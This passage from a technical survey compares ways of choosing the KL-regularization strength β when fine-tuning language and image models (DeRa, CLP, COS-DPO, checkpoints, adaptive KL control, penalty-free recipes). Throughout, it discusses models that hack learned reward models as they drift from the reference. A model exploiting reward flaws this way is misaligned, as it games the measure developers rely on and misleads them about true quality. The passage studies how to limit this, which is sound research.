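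The paper's other experiments vary the weights on several rewards at a fixed β. With three rewards, CLP beat rewarded soups at intermediate weightings but lost when a single reward had all the weight, where rewarded soups is just a model trained for that one reward. CLP lost there even though it trained for 30,000 updates and each dedicated model for only 10,000, which is the clearest sign in the paper that sharing a network across settings reduces performance at individual settings.

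Training on intermediate settings probably helps more when varying the mix of rewards than when varying the regularization strength β. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues give an example with three outputs, where the first reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.75 and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.75. The third output is best when the rewards count equally, but without a KL penalty the best model for each reward never produces it, so mixing the two models can't recover it. With one reward and a varying β, every intermediate optimum is a geometric mixture of the optima at the smallest and largest β, so training at intermediate values only has to correct errors in approximating that mixture.

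### Conditioned preference optimization

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) conditions DPO in the same way, giving the network the importance of each of several objectives as input. For language models, it turns these numbers into a mask over eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt, because a model that reads tokens has no natural input for a continuous value.

Ren and colleagues measured training time on a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training 11 separate models for 11 weightings took 94,156 seconds on eight A100s, while one conditioned run took 8,520, almost exactly one-eleventh as long. Both approaches covered the range of tradeoffs equally well by the paper's summary measure. A conditioned run can therefore take about as long as one ordinary run, although Ren and colleagues note that it may need more passes through the data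 to converge.

All of those language models had β = 0.1. To change the overall strength afterward, Ren and colleagues mix the outputs of the trained and reference models, as DeRa does. They feed β to the network only in a second version of the method, which gives each objective its own β. The network still receives only the ratios between these values, and mixing sets their common scale.

Ren and colleagues tested this second version on ranking web pages, using a transformer with at most five layers. Changing one objective's β shifted the results in the expected direction, but networks with fewer layers gave noisier and less regular tradeoffs. When the range of interest was 0.9 to 1.1, drawing β from 0.83 to 1.2 during training gave erratic results, and they recommend training on a wider range than the one of interest.

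Most other recent work conditions the model on something other than β. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) adapts DPO to condition on examples of a particular user's preferences, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the model's caution about risk adjustable.

For image generators, *HyperAlign* (2026) uses a second network to adjust the generator's weights for each prompt and denoising step, but the regularization strength stays fixed. *MIRO* (2025) uses no KL penalty. It gives the generator reward scores as an input during pretraining, and the user can then control their influence through the guidance scale without retraining. The guidance scale has no fixed conversion to β, the regularization strength in Diffusion-DPO.

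Conditioning Diffusion-DPO on β looks feasible, since diffusion networks already take one number, the noise level, as input. The main difficulty would be that early gradients at β = 10,000 are 20 times as large as those at β = 500. Optimizers such as RMSprop mostly cancel this difference when each β has its own run, but in a shared run they rescale by an average over all the strengths, and the large values dominate. Dividing each loss by its β would remove the initial imbalance without changing the optimum for any β.

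*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in models that build structures such as molecules piece by piece. These models take a temperature as input, which has much the same role as β. Different temperatures required very different gradients and logit sizes, which made training difficult. Multiplying the logits by a learned function of the temperature greatly reduced the problem. CLP's λ similarly scales the weight change by 1/β before any learning takes place.

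### Distilling a mixture into one model

A developer who has found a good λ by mixing two models' outputs may want a single model that behaves the same way. Zhu and colleagues train one by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. In their method, TrRa, the teacher is the DeRa mixture at a chosen λ. The student starts as the reference model, and training reduces the KL divergence between its prediction and the mixture's at each token of a set of existing responses.

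The student runs at normal speed, but λ can't be adjusted after training, so each value requires its own short training run. The student also learns the token-by-token mixture, including the mixture's errors.

The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as the reference. The anchor was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers had trained from the reference model with 3,800 A100-hours of reinforcement learning on math problems. Each distillation took only 200 steps with 16 responses per step. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average reduction in tokens compared with the reference model.

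| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4% |
| DeepScaleR (anchor) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 47.8% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8% |
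| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 54.6% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60.5% |

Zhu and colleagues highlight a 54.63% cut in tokens without loss of performance, compared with 33.86% for DeepScaleR. They got this by repeating the method, mixing the reference model with the λ = 2 student, again at λ = 2, and distilling the result. The final student is about as accurate as the reference model, but 4 to 8 points less accurate than DeepScaleR. The λ = 1.5 student is a fairer comparison, because it matched or slightly beat DeepScaleR on all three tests and used slightly fewer tokens.

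These figures measure how much shorter the reasoning became, not how well the method chooses β. The experiment includes no model retrained at another strength, and the best λ depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for shorter answers.

The repeated runs also suggest that a student's nominal λ is unreliable. Doubling the logit shift twice should give the same model as λ = 4, but the student trained this way wrote less than the student at λ = 10 and was less accurate than the student at λ = 5. Either 200 steps were too few to reach the more distant targets, or errors from one distillation carried over into the next.

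### An adapter with a dial

InRa, the second method from Zhu and colleagues, keeps regularization strength adjustable after training. It copies the model's bottom layer, inserts the copy before the original layers and sets parts of it to zero so that it initially has no effect. Training adjusts only this added layer. To generate a token, the model processes the text both with and without the added layer, and mixes the two sets of logits with weight λ.

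InRa is a form of DeRa in which the anchor and the reference model share one copy of nearly all their weights. It trains at a single regularization strength, β, and uses the mixing identity to obtain the others. The anchor and reference still run separately through the remaining layers, which doubles the memory for stored intermediate results and slows generation.

Training the adapter for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for full DPO. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 30.5 at λ = 0.5 to 45.1 at λ = 1 and 50.8 at λ = 1.5, then leveled off. Over the same range, its MT-Bench score for second replies fell from 7.53 to 5.94 out of 10. The preference data contained only single-turn conversations, so a developer who looked at Arena-Hard alone would have set λ too high for longer chats.

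Zhu and colleagues also propose the adapter as a cheap way to tune β and the learning rate before full training. Their own Arena-Hard scores give this only weak support:

| β | Learning rate | Adapter | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 45.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 33.2 | 45.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 38.3 | 31.0 |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.9 | 9.7 |

The same setting is best in both columns, but the adapter's second-best and worst settings are reversed under full training. With only four settings and one run of each, the agreement on the best setting could easily be luck.

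### What a conditioned run leaves unsolved

Conditioned training requires developers to choose a range of strengths before the run begins, which is itself a search for β. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues picked their lower limit after observing that it was high enough to prevent reward hacking but still let the model change noticeably. A developer with a new reward would have to find that limit again, probably with a few ordinary runs. If they set it very low to be safe, much of the training would go to models that exploit the reward.

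The model also trains on only part of the data at each strength. If λ is sampled as in CLP, about 1,000 of the 10,000 updates fall within 10% of β = 0.02, and about 200 fall within 10% of β = 0.1. Training at nearby strengths also improves the model at a given strength, so the effective number of updates is larger, but a dedicated run would use all 10,000.

Under CLP's formula, the learned weight change at 2β_min is also exactly half the change at β_min, however long training lasts. After a short run, CLP would therefore exaggerate the effect of β, just as an averaged anchor does.

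For choosing β, the alternative to a conditioned run is to train a single anchor and use DeRa, which takes about the same training compute. Conditioned training is better suited to a public service that lets users set the strength, because DeRa's slower generation matters most there.

The learning rate and the length of training still need tuning. Conditioning on β would reduce the 54-run joint sweep described earlier to nine runs, if each run needed no extra updates. But all six strengths in a run would share one learning rate, and in the Qwen runs above, the higher rate did far more damage at β = 0.005 than at β = 0.01.

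## Finding the strength with fewer or shorter training runs

A training run starts at the reference model and drifts further from it as training continues. A developer who saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during one run therefore gets a series of models with increasing drift. If these checkpoints are as good as models that finished training under a larger β, one run can replace a sweep.

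### Reading the tradeoff from checkpoints

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with drift. In place of human ratings, they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to score highly on one of the smaller models.

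Gold reward rose with drift, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1. If a is twice b, for example, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats. Since the curve has only two constants, a developer could fit it to early checkpoints and estimate the peak before training reaches it. The estimate would be fragile, because a/b sits in an exponent. Raising a/b from 2 to 2.2 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11 nats.

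When Gao and colleagues varied β, all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, which they compare to early stopping. When this holds, a single run with no penalty covers the whole curve, so a developer can evaluate its checkpoints and keep the best one.

For the 14-billion-parameter DPO runs described earlier, this would take about 200 GPU-hours, including tests after every tenth of training, instead of 1,200 for six strengths. But the tests have to measure true quality, not the training reward. If people judge the outputs, ten checkpoints need as many judgments as ten separate models.

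A developer may still want a value of β, for instance to use in a later run. For the ideal models π_β, the slope of average training reward against KL equals β. In the three-response example, moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the reward from 1.06 to 1.59 and the KL from 0.30 to 1.06, a slope of about 0.7, between the two values of β. The slope at the best checkpoint therefore gives an estimate of β, but a rough one, because real checkpoints fall short of the ideal tradeoff, as the *WARP* experiments showed.

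### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be sensitive to other training settings. A later test on language models supports part of that result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all five models hacked the reward to a similar degree. The penalty brought no visible benefit, but it also didn't stop training in time to prevent the hacking, so any useful β would have to be above 0.1.

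In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without a KL penalty. The last three columns of the table show general quality on a separate set of prompts. DeQA is an automatic measure of technical image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
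|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss in task score, though training took longer. On PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical images. The table compares finished runs, so an earlier checkpoint from a run without the penalty may have lost less quality. But to match the penalized model, it would also need nearly the same task score.

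The two findings can be reconciled. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty gives more training reward for the same KL, but in their experiment the extra reward was worthless because it came from errors in the reward model. GenEval and text accuracy measure whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, so a higher score is a real gain, and using a penalty to reach it with less drift is better than stopping early. Checkpoints are therefore a good substitute for a β sweep when the reward comes from a model trained to imitate human judgment, and a poorer one when the reward is accurate but leaves out things a developer wants to keep.

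Other image experiments had similar results. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), training on GenEval with β = 0.01 improved most other quality measures compared with no penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter image generator on several rewards at once, and β = 0.001 raised the final score on GenEval2, a newer version of the test, without lowering any individual reward. The penalty slowed early reward hacking on the easier objectives, leaving more of the training signal for the harder one.

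How training reaches a given reward can matter for language models too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a single run at β = 0.06 with a run at β = 0.3 that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Each replacement lets the model move further, and five rounds at 0.3 have the same ideal optimum as one run at 0.06. At step 1,200 the two runs had similar training rewards, but the run with replacements had a significantly higher gold reward.

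The same paper shows how much results can vary with the random seed. With an ordinary KL penalty and early stopping, three seeds of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. The best stopping point in one run may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Checkpoints in direct preference methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also get worse when the model drifts too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each, and saved four intermediate checkpoints per run. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

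For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. The curve from Gao and colleagues fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fit about equally well. IPO drifted less than the other methods at the same β and was less prone to decline.

Most weakly regularized runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data), then declined as KL kept rising. A developer who tests only the final model would conclude that β was too small, when a checkpoint from the first quarter might have been good enough. Saving early checkpoints requires almost no extra resources and avoids this mistake.

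The training statistics don't help find that checkpoint. In DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranks correctly had much relationship with the win rate. This matches what Mahadik and colleagues found for loss on held-out pairs.

### Aiming at a target KL

Instead of stopping at the right amount of drift, a developer can adjust β during training to hold the model there. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each batch, their controller measures the current KL and computes

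e = (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

β rises if the model has drifted too far from the reference and falls if it is too close. The limits on e mean that β can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches and a tenfold change takes at least about 115. The runs on writing style had about 1,950 batches, so the controller had time to correct even a very bad starting value.

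A controller has two advantages over a fixed β. First, it adapts to the scale of the reward, so if every reward were ten times larger, β would end up ten times larger and the drift would stay the same. Second, if training comes close to its optimum, the final β is the fixed strength that would have produced the target KL. In the three-response example, a target of 1.06 nats would lead to β = 0.5.

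But the developer now has to choose the target, and the right value is also unknown. KL adds up over tokens, so the same target allows ten times as much drift per token in a 100-token response as in a 1,000-token one. Targets also don't carry over between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, because some of the drift is unrelated to the reward.

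The starting value of β can still need tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched over initial values from 0.2 to 0.4. It discarded every run that ended above 20 nats because large drift tended to make the text repetitive.

A slow controller can also overshoot. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO started at β = 0.05 with adaptive control, and the reward began to fall partway through training because the model had already drifted so far that the growing penalty outweighed the reward. A faster controller or a larger initial β might have prevented this, but each is another setting to tune.

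### How the target should depend on the data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow more drift before its errors dominate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive how much more in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses suits any given prompt.

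Two limits then apply to the improvement over the reference model. A drift of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ·√(2K). The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the rest, so even the best choice among the suitable ones can't beat the average by more than σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The total gain is therefore at most

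σ·√( 2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

Once K passes the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit and only increases the risk of reward hacking. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1%, the logarithm is 6.4 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000, so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

A test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

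The law is more useful for adjusting a known target than for choosing an initial one, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The experiments also used best-of-n and reweighting instead of training. Reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same reward, so a KL budget from this formula would probably be too small for PPO.

### Setting β by batch or by example

DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so it has no running KL to control. Some variants instead adjust β according to the preference data. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that the best β depends on how different the two responses in a pair are.

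One experiment used a dataset of human conversations with an assistant, in which the preferred and rejected replies are similar in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on a 1.4-billion-parameter model lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. When text from a small model replaced the rejected replies, the two replies in each pair became easy to tell apart, and a larger β improved the results. Easy pairs contain little information, and a model with weak regularization can overfit them.

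For each pair, β-DPO computes a margin M, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards at a base strength β_0, which is usually 0.1. It then sets β for the whole batch to

β_batch = β_0·[1 + s·(M_batch − M_0)]

where M_batch is the average margin in the batch, M_0 is a moving average over past batches, and s is a sensitivity between 0 and 1. With β_0 = 0.1 and s = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the moving average gets β = 0.12. The method also filters out pairs with extreme margins, which often have wrong labels or little to teach. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters.

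Despite these gains, developers still have to find β. The formula gives some batches more regularization and others less, but because M_0 follows the average margin, the average of β_batch stays close to β_0, which the developer chooses. The formula also adds two new settings, s and the speed of the moving average.

Researchers disagree about whether to go further and set β for each pair. Wu and colleagues argue that doing so makes training unstable. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counters that if the quality of each pair should determine β, a batch average defeats the purpose. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model's preference between the two responses would change under a slightly larger and a slightly smaller β. It adjusts β for that pair only if the preference changes consistently in one direction. The test adds no significant computation.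 Like β-DPO, the method needs a starting value of β to adjust from.

### Tuning on small models

Developers often choose settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes the usual procedure in pretraining. Developers find the best values at several small scales, fit a rule for how those values change with scale, and extrapolate. Based on figures that Mahadik and colleagues reported, testing six regularization strengths on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and then training once at 14 billion parameters would take about 600 GPU-hours, half as many as testing all six at 14 billion.

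Most research on this procedure concerns the learning rate, and even the best learning rate carries over only partly. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP, which scales a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width. The best peak learning rate stayed the same for wider networks but fell with the inverse cube root of the run's length, so a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

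Reinforcement learning may follow different rules. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents to play video games and found that the best learning rate did not fall as compute grew. The fitted rules predicted settings close to the best ones, but fitting them required testing 196 combinations at each compute budget (7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 model sizes). That is worthwhile only before a very large run.

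The evidence on whether the best β changes with model size is thin and mixed. The sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues can't show whether it does, because the lowest value in the grid performed best every time. In *Linear-DPO*, the best strength was twice as high for SDXL as for the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Two results on drift suggest when a β tuned on a small model might work on a larger one. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, so a KL target found on the small model would have worked on the large one. In the DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger models at the same β, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. A β that suited this model would probably have restrained the 6.9-billion-parameter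 model too much. The difference between the two results makes sense because a DPO model is its own reward model, so changing the model's size also changes the quality of the reward.

The direction of an effect carries over between model sizes more easily than the best value does. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to be more confident in their own answers, which can make them overconfident and repetitive. A penalty of β = 0.005 slowed this at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison included only that value and zero, so it can't show whether the best β was the same at both sizes.

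Fitted rules can also fail outside the range of the experiments. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) repeated its tests under 13 training settings, with 70 runs each, and predicted the results for each setting from the other 12. The predictions worked for settings between those already fitted but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters.

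The same experiments show that the effect of β can depend on seemingly unrelated details, such as how advantages are scaled. An advantage is a response's reward minus the average for its group. A penalty of β = 1 made learning harder, but when the advantages were also divided by their standard deviation, learning was about as hard as with neither change. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages, which has much the same effect as a smaller β. A developer who copies β from a small experiment therefore has to copy the advantage scaling too.

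### Extrapolating from short runs

Khatri and colleagues kept the model size fixed and predicted long reinforcement learning runs from their early stages. They fitted the average success rate R on held-out problems to

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R_0 is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which half the improvement has happened, and B sets how steep the curve is. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 predicted a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

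Short runs would have been misleading without the fitted ceilings, because smaller batches did better at first and larger ones later overtook them. Allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Computing the final layer's output at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or normalize the advantages, mostly affected how fast the model learned.

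None of these experiments included a KL penalty, so they provide no evidence about β. If the method did work for β, it would save less than half of a sweep's compute. Running six strengths to the halfway point and finishing only the best one is equivalent to 3.5 full runs instead of 6.

β is probably harder to extrapolate than batch size, because early in training the model is still so close to the reference that the penalty hardly affects it. In the one-weight network described earlier, models trained at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 differed by only 3% after a short run but by a factor of two after a long one. A developer can't learn much about β until at least some runs begin to level off.

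Another problem is that the curve can only rise toward a ceiling, while true quality under a learned reward often rises and then falls. A fit to the training reward would favor the smallest β, and a fit to human ratings from before the peak would miss the decline. The form Gao and colleagues proposed allows for a peak, so it would be a better starting point for choosing β under a learned reward.

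### Training without a penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models avoid choosing β by removing the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, briefly argues that restricting a model's drift isn't necessary because the model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. DAPO also checks final answers automatically, instead of using a learned reward model, to avoid reward hacking. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, follows DAPO in leaving out the penalty.

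Removing the penalty also saves compute and memory, because the developer doesn't need to run the reference model or keep it in memory. GRPO with an automatic answer check takes about 10N operations per token by the counts given earlier, and the reference model accounts for 2N of them.

DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a penalty. The model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model, and took half as many training steps. Strong results are therefore possible without a penalty, but the paper doesn't show that removing it helped. It adds five changes one at a time to a GRPO baseline that scored 30%, and removing the penalty is not one of them.

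Other developers kept the KL term. It appears in the REINFORCE++ algorithm and in the method behind one of the Kimi models, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of recipes for training reasoning models.

The main argument for keeping a small penalty is that it preserves variety among correct solutions. Suppose a problem has two correct solution strategies, which the reference model uses 30% and 10% of the time. As β approaches zero, the ideal π_β drops the wrong strategies but keeps the ratio between the correct ones, so it uses them 75% and 25% of the time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that training with no penalty collapses onto the correct strategy that was most likely at the start. Setting β to exactly zero can therefore produce a very different model from setting it close to zero, if training lasts long enough.

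Some experiments show similar collapses. Without a penalty, the image generators in *Flow-GRPO* lost their variety when they trained on PickScore. *UpSkill* (2026) trained three language models to produce distinct kinds of solutions. In one of the three, performance often collapsed at β = 0, and a KL penalty prevented this. That training used an unusual reward for variety and no reward for correctness, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary math training.

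### What limits drift without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty, most recipes limit how much the model changes at each step. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the response, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set range. DAPO sets this range to 0.8–1.28, raising the upper limit from the usual 1.2 because 1.2 made the model's responses too uniform too quickly.

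Clipping limits how much the model can change in each round, but not how much it can change over many rounds. Under DAPO's limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in one round, but after 16 rounds it could exceed 50%. Gao and colleagues, who used PPO without a KL penalty in most of their experiments, note that PPO's limit on each step also made total drift grow much more slowly. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

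*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if the model updates only once on each batch of its own outputs, because the ratio is then always 1. This leaves the KL penalty as GRPO's only working restraint. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that ordinary clipping also fails to restrain updates toward high-scoring images in flow-matching models. Correcting this reduced overoptimization but could not eliminate reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

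A recipe without β still has many settings to tune. DAPO has two clipping limits, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and a penalty that begins when a response passes 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. It also discards problems that the model always or never solves, because they give it no training signal. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's loss was much more sensitive to its clipping limits than the alternative loss CISPO, which reached a similar performance ceiling in their final recipe with less tuning.

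The number of training steps also matters more without a penalty, because nothing pulls the model back toward the reference. A developer with a reliable answer check can often train until accuracy levels off, but one using a learned reward has to evaluate checkpoints for true quality and choose where to stop.

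## Checking whether a cheap method picks the right strength

A substitute for a sweep that uses less compute has to put the regularization strengths in roughly the right order, so that the developer chooses one nearly as good as the best. It doesn't have to reproduce the score of every retrained model.

Let s_i be the score of the model retrained at strength i, and let s_i + e_i be the score of its imitation, where e_i is the error. The imitations rank strength i above the truly best strength, b, only if

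e_i − e_b > s_b − s_i

The right-hand side is the loss from choosing i, so the loss is always smaller than the difference between the two errors. An error that is the same at every strength cancels out, however large it is. But even a tiny error can reverse the order of two strengths whose scores are almost equal. The error should therefore be compared with the gaps between the scores at different strengths rather than with the average score.

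Manujith and colleagues partly make this comparison. They note that when DeRaDiff interpolates on SDXL, its median PickScore error is 0.00028, only about 20% of the standard deviation of 0.0014. That figure matches the standard deviation of the six retrained models' average scores, and nearly all of it comes from one bad model, at β = 500. Among the other five, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, which is smaller than the median error.

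### DeRaDiff's ranking from one anchor

With the anchor at β = 2,000, the PickScores given earlier put β = 1,000 first among the retrained models, at 0.2314, just ahead of 2,000 at 0.2313. The imitation of β = 1,000 scored only 0.2296, so a developer relying on DeRaDiff would have chosen 2,000. The other two measures give these results:

| Target β | HPS v2, retrained | HPS v2, DeRaDiff | CLIP, retrained | CLIP, DeRaDiff |
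|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 | 0.3628 | 0.3643 |
| 1,000 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 | 0.3757 | 0.3738 |
| 2,000 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 | 0.3752 | 0.3752 |
| 5,000 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 | 0.3763 | 0.3751 |
| 8,000 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 | 0.3751 | 0.3752 |
| 10,000 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 | 0.3752 | 0.3751 |

All three measures correctly rank β = 500 last. The other five strengths form ten pairs, and the next table shows how many of these DeRaDiff ordered the same way as retraining did.

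| Measure | Best β, retrained | Best β, DeRaDiff | Loss | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 5 of 10 |
| HPS v2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| CLIP | 5,000 | 2,000 or 8,000 (tied) | 0.0011 or 0.0012 | 1 of 10, with 3 ties |

DeRaDiff's ranking matches that of the retrained models perfectly on HPS v2, but it is no better than chance on PickScore and worse than chance on CLIP. Many of the score gaps are so small that a second batch of images might reorder the retrained models too, so the poor results on PickScore and CLIP don't prove that DeRaDiff failed.

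The loss on PickScore is also negligible. PickScore predicts how often people will prefer one image to another by multiplying the score difference by about 100 and applying the logistic function σ, so a gap of 0.0001 corresponds to a preference of 50.2% to 49.8%. The error at β = 1,000 matters more, because it implies that people would prefer the anchor about 54% of the time, although the two models are tied. A developer who saw only the imitations would conclude that quality starts to fall once β drops below 2,000, but the retrained models show no clear decline until β is somewhere between 1,000 and 500.

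DeRaDiff is better at locating the region where regularization is much too weak. Manujith and colleagues trained extra SDXL models between β = 250 and β = 1,500, where PickScore changes fastest, and used DeRaDiff to imitate them from anchors at β = 750 and β = 1,000. They report that PickScore rose with β for both the retrained models and the imitations.

Any such comparison also favors the anchor, because its own score is exact while imitations of other strengths tend to score slightly too low. A narrow win for the anchor's own strength is therefore weak evidence that this strength is best. With the anchor at 2,000, 12 of the 15 imitated scores were below the retrained ones, and the anchor came first or tied for first on every measure. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, none of the 15 interpolations scored above its retrained model on HPS v2. The bias is not universal, since the PickScore errors for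 interpolation on SDXL averaged almost zero.

### Choosing the anchor's strength

On SDXL, the average PickScore error was 0.0004 for interpolation and 0.0049 for extrapolation. Retrained scores vary by only 0.0006 from β = 1,000 to β = 10,000, so the extrapolation error can easily hide the best strength. This is a reason to train the anchor at the weakly regularized end of the range, so that every other strength requires only interpolation.

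In theory, reward hacking by a weakly regularized anchor does no harm, although the risk of it is the argument against using one. A model retrained at β = 2,000 learns from the same flawed reward as an anchor at β = 500 but follows it less closely, and mixing at λ = 0.25 imitates this. Interpolation also shrinks the anchor's errors, while extrapolation magnifies them.

The FID test described earlier gives some support to this theory, because the imitations of the β = 2,000 model ended up about equally close to it no matter how badly the anchor was hacked.

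If the anchor is too weak, its smallest probabilities become unreliable and training may become unstable. A reasonable choice is the smallest β that keeps training stable and the outputs varied.

The developer can then check the choice by looking at where the best λ falls. If the score peaks between 0 and 1, the range probably includes the best strength. If the score is still rising at λ = 1, the best strength may be weaker than the anchor's, and the safest response is to train another anchor. For the results above, this rule would have led to a second SDXL run at β = 1,000 or below. That run would have found almost no improvement on PickScore, so the check can require a full training run for little gain.

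### A retraining check on Zephyr-7b

Liu and colleagues used DeRa tests on the chat model Zephyr-7b to choose a new regularization strength, then trained a model at that strength. The MT-Bench score was close to its highest at λ = 1 (the public version, with β = 0.1), so weaker regularization offered little improvement. But the score was nearly as high at λ = 0.5, which imitates β = 0.2.

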